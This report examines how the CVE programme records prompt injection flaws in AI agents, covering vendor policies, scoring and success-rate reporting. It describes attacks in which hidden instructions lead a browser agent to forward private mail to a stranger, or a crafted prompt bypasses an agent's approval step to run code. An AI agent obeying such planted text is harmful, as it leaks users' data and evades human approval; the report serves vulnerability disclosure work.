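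A rule added in August limits a vendor's power to keep finders quiet. A CNA must offer a way to request an identifier without terms that would prevent the identifier from being assigned or published, or it loses the first chance to assign one. Anthropic's bounty terms, which forbid finders from revealing that a flaw exists until Anthropic agrees, would probably not meet this requirement if they applied to the only way to request an identifier.

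The CVE Program has also planned for AI companies that find flaws in other people's products. Its six-month *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets participating companies assign CVE identifiers to such flaws unless the vendor is itself a CNA. OpenAI is a CNA, so a participating company couldn't assign an identifier to a flaw in its agent. If the vendor is a start-up that isn't a CNA, the AI company can assign an identifier and publish the record after 72 hours, provided no other CNA has done so. The pilot requires human validation and prior notice to the vendor, but a start-up that wants someone other than a competitor to write the record has to act quickly.

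### What the large AI companies record

OpenAI (2025) generally doesn't reserve CVE identifiers for problems on its own servers. It assigns them to important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes, and its CVE policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and similar model behaviour. The tent attack would be a borderline case in Atlas. People install the browser, but OpenAI can repair the flaw by replacing the model the browser uses, without users having to do anything.

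OpenAI's policy is generally not to assign CVE identifiers to cloud flaws, though it leaves room for exceptions. This fits poorly with the CVE rules, which recommend an identifier for any flaw that could cause significant harm, even if customers have no fix to install. A flaw that leaks a mailbox would be a strong example. A vendor that states in advance that it won't assign an identifier also can't delay the process once the flaw is public, because the decision passes to a Root.

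Microsoft is more open about its hosted assistants. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes a flaw in M365 Copilot that let an attacker obtain information. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, told users they didn't need to do anything, and said it published the record for transparency. CIRCL's copy of another record, *CVE-2026-21521*, covers an information leak in Word Copilot and carries the hosted-service tag.

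Google Cloud assigns CVE identifiers to critical flaws even when customers don't need to act, SecurityWeek reported. A July 2026 entry in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* lists one for a flaw that could have let one customer take over another's code repository. That flaw wasn't in an AI agent, so the entry shows only that Google is willing to assign identifiers to flaws it fixes on its own servers.

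Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* reports that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, with a scope that includes its services as well as its software. The scope allows Anthropic to number flaws in hosted agents but doesn't oblige it to. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Black Eye Grows as External Commodity AI Exposes Vulns*, a hostile blog post, describes three Claude Code flaws that received identifiers even though Anthropic's disclosure programme had dismissed two of them as informational. Anthropic now gets the first chance to decide whether such flaws should get a CVE number.

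None of the three companies that paid Guan for attacks on their coding agents assigned a CVE identifier, so a company's general policy on these identifiers doesn't reliably predict how it will handle a particular prompt injection. The Next Web pointed out that vulnerability scanners can't flag an old version without an identifier.

### How the rules fit prompt injection

Some agent flaws fit the catalogue easily. GCVE lists an August 2026 record for a tool in Amazon's Strands Agents kit. A crafted prompt could bypass the human approval step and run code on the agent's machine. The record includes the fixed version, as it would for any other software flaw.

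The tent attack is harder to classify if the vendor's main defence is a filter. Under the rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method usually isn't a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective, so a vendor could argue that the attacker merely found a sentence the filter missed. The finder has the better argument, because the harm comes from the agent's tendency to forward private mail on a stranger's instructions, which no filter changes, and because the rules state that CNAs should assign an identifier when they can't reach a clear decision.

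If a repair is incomplete, the CVE Numbering Authority may reuse the old identifier or assign a new one. Perplexity's repeated repairs to Comet could therefore fall under one identifier or several.

Under CVE rules, products with the same weakness share an identifier if they share the vulnerable code, and should otherwise get separate ones. When products are vulnerable because of how they use another product, each gets its own identifier as long as there is a safe way to use that other product. Suppose four companies build agents on one model. The tent attack would produce four identifiers if an approval step would make the model safe to use, and one if nothing would. Experts could easily disagree about which is true, and their answer would change how many flaws each company appears to have.

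### Recording an attack that works some of the time

A CVE record must name the product, describe the flaw and link to a public source, but it doesn't have to include a success rate. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the model version and how the finder reached it, such as through a website or another company's product. Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name but not for these details. The following example, with invented details, shows what a fuller record of the tent attack might contain.

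| Fact | Example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and model | Birch Browser 4.2, with the model in use on 1 February 2027 | The vendor can change the model without changing the browser |
| Tools and settings | Web and mail access on, approval step off | The agent can't leak mail that it can't open |
| Success | The test message reached the attacker's address | A partial success might be harmless |
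| Result before the fix | 6 successes in 200 trials | The rate means little without the number of trials |
| Result after the fix | 0 in 200 with the original text, 4 in 200 with new wordings | The fix may have blocked only the reported sentence |
| Tester | The coordinator, on 26 February | The vendor and the finder both have an interest in the result |

If an attack succeeds in six of 200 trials, the observed rate is 3 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 1 and 6 percent. If it never succeeds in 200 trials after the fix, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent. With only ten clean trials, the limit would be 26 percent, so readers learn very little from a record marked "fixed and retested" without the number of trials.

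Recording an attack's success rate and the number of trials would also help in a dispute. Plugin Vulnerabilities (2023) noted that the original policy let people dispute a record that lacked enough information to re-create the flaw. A vendor that tries the attack ten times without success might dispute the record in good faith, but with the rate and number of trials, it can see that ten attempts are too few.

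The CVE format has optional fields, and the AI pilot already recommends recording the configurations in which an attack works. The CVE programme could therefore collect attack success rates without starting a new catalogue, although somebody would still have to pay for the trials that measure them.

### Severity scores

Severity is usually scored with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and can give different results for the same agent flaw. One flaw in Claude Code required an attacker to get untrusted text in front of the agent. NVD shows a score of 7.1 from GitHub, which assigned the flaw its CVE number, while GitLab's *Advisory Database* gives 7.5 under an older version of CVSS. GitHub's score is for an attack in which a user plays some part, and the score in GitLab's database is for one that involves no user.

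Neither score includes a success rate. The closest setting in the older version is attack complexity, which can only be low or high. Changing it from low to high, with everything else unchanged, would reduce the score from 7.5 to 5.9. A scorer would have to choose one of those two numbers whether the attack worked 2 percent of the time or 60 percent. It would be more useful to score the damage from a successful attack and publish the success rate beside it.

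CISA also rates flaws by answering a few fixed questions instead of calculating a score. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24307* (2026) shows its answers for an M365 Copilot flaw with a CVSS score of 9.3. CISA knew of no exploitation, thought an attacker couldn't automate the attack, and rated its technical impact as total. For indirect prompt injection in general, it is hard to say whether an attack can be automated, because one planted review can reach thousands of agents with no further effort by the attacker.

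### A separate catalogue or a broader CVE

The CVE programme formed an AI working group in August 2024 to decide which AI flaws belong in the catalogue, according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. By October 2025, the group had drafted a playbook that covered prompt injection. The group told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications that use models rather than in the models themselves.

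NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that a CVE identifier should help users find and fix a specific weakness, whereas a record that a model can be fooled would be true of every model. The one possible exception it gives is a model deliberately poisoned during training. NVIDIA makes AI models, so it would benefit from a rule that kept most model flaws out of the CVE catalogue. Its argument is sound when the application can block the attack, but weaker when the fix is a new model, because people still running the old one need to know to replace it.

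StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* opposed a CVE-like system for AI models on the grounds that CVE already contains too much noise and that AI systems don't behave the same way every time. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* describes the opposite view, in which a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whatever mechanism makes it work. The second view is more convincing for agents, because a user's bank statements are leaked whether the attacker used SQL injection or a hidden instruction.

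A separate catalogue would suit hallucinations and biased answers, which need no attacker. It would work less well for hijacked agents, because many attacks combine a fault in ordinary code with a model that follows the attacker's instructions, and someone would have to decide which catalogue each attack belonged in. Customers would also have to check two lists. A contributor to oss-sec, a security mailing list, proposed a lower class of identifier for issues that don't justify a full CVE entry. This might suit attacks that rarely work, but vendors would have an incentive to use it for more serious flaws.

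### Whether the programme can take on more

The CVE programme is already struggling with the number of reports. More than 100,000 flaws entered the record in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, as Clubic reported that month in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. In the spring, Jerry Gamblin of Cisco had expected 70,135 for the whole year, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The danger to users doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the catalogue. Attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of the flaws, according to Clubic's article. Gamblin told a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July that CVE exists to name flaws, so its growth is no reason to panic.

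The growth still creates work. At the same forum, CISA's Daniel Larson said that CNAs of last resort depend on vendors to validate reports, and that overloaded vendors may not do so in time. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry* reports that NIST, the American standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, has cut back the number of flaws it analyzes. Since April 2026, it has added scores and other details only for flaws that attackers are known to exploit and flaws in software that the federal government uses or that NIST classes as critical. For many AI agents, the vendor's own severity score may be the only one.

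Funding is another concern. MITRE runs the programme under a $57.8 million contract with CISA and warned in April 2025 that the contract was about to expire. Board members who asked to see the contract's terms got no answer, according to The Record. A member asked again in January 2026, and the programme's secretariat said it couldn't provide them. ENISA became a Root for European bodies in November 2025, which spreads the work but doesn't settle who will pay for the central services.

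The programme has coped partly by recruiting more CNAs, many of them vendors. More of the work is now done by people who know the products, but more companies also judge reports about their own products. If the programme wants success rates for agents, it will have to ask finders and vendors to supply them, since it can't run hundreds of trials for each record.

### What a public record does to competition

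CVE records include the dates on which a CNA reserved the identifier and published the record. If a rival says that a vendor ignored a flaw for six months, an early reservation date would show that a CNA had started handling the flaw. A late date proves less, because some vendors reserve an identifier only after confirming the flaw. Adding the date of the first report would make the record much more useful in a dispute between competitors.

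A CVE record can credit the finder in an optional field, but its description may not name the finder or contain advertising. The ban on advertising would have kept Brave's praise for its own browser out of a record on Opera Neon. The rules don't require the credit to include the finder's employer, which readers would need to know to tell that the finder is a competitor.

Public records also make silent fixes easier to notice. By 2 November 2026, the findings in Anthropic's ledger had received 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on GitHub, but some maintainers had released a fix without either. The finder can ask for the missing record, and a competitor has more reason than most finders to keep asking.

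Counting CVE records is a bad way to compare vendors. One website's page *Anthropic claude code Vulnerabilities* lists 26 records for Claude Code, while another page on the same site, *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities*, lists 34 for the same product under a different spelling of the company's name. Even an accurate count depends on the vendor's policy for publishing records. If two companies each repair ten flaws on their servers and two in installed software, a company that follows Microsoft's practice might publish 12 records and one that follows OpenAI's might publish two, so the more open company would appear to have six times as many flaws.

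A rival could abuse the CVE system by requesting an identifier for every trivial flaw it finds in a competitor's agent. Bad records are hard to remove. In runZero's count of about 40,000 records for 2025, 120 carried a "disputed" tag and CNAs had withdrawn only 18 others after a dispute. A study reported by SecurityBrief found that many maintainers would rather fix a questionable bug than contest it. A vendor that disputes a record can at least have its objection added, so that customers can see both sides.

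Customers comparing agents would learn more from how often the same attacks succeed against each one, with the same tools switched on, than from how many CVE records each has. Publishing those success rates would also remove the advantage that a vendor now gains by recording as little as possible.
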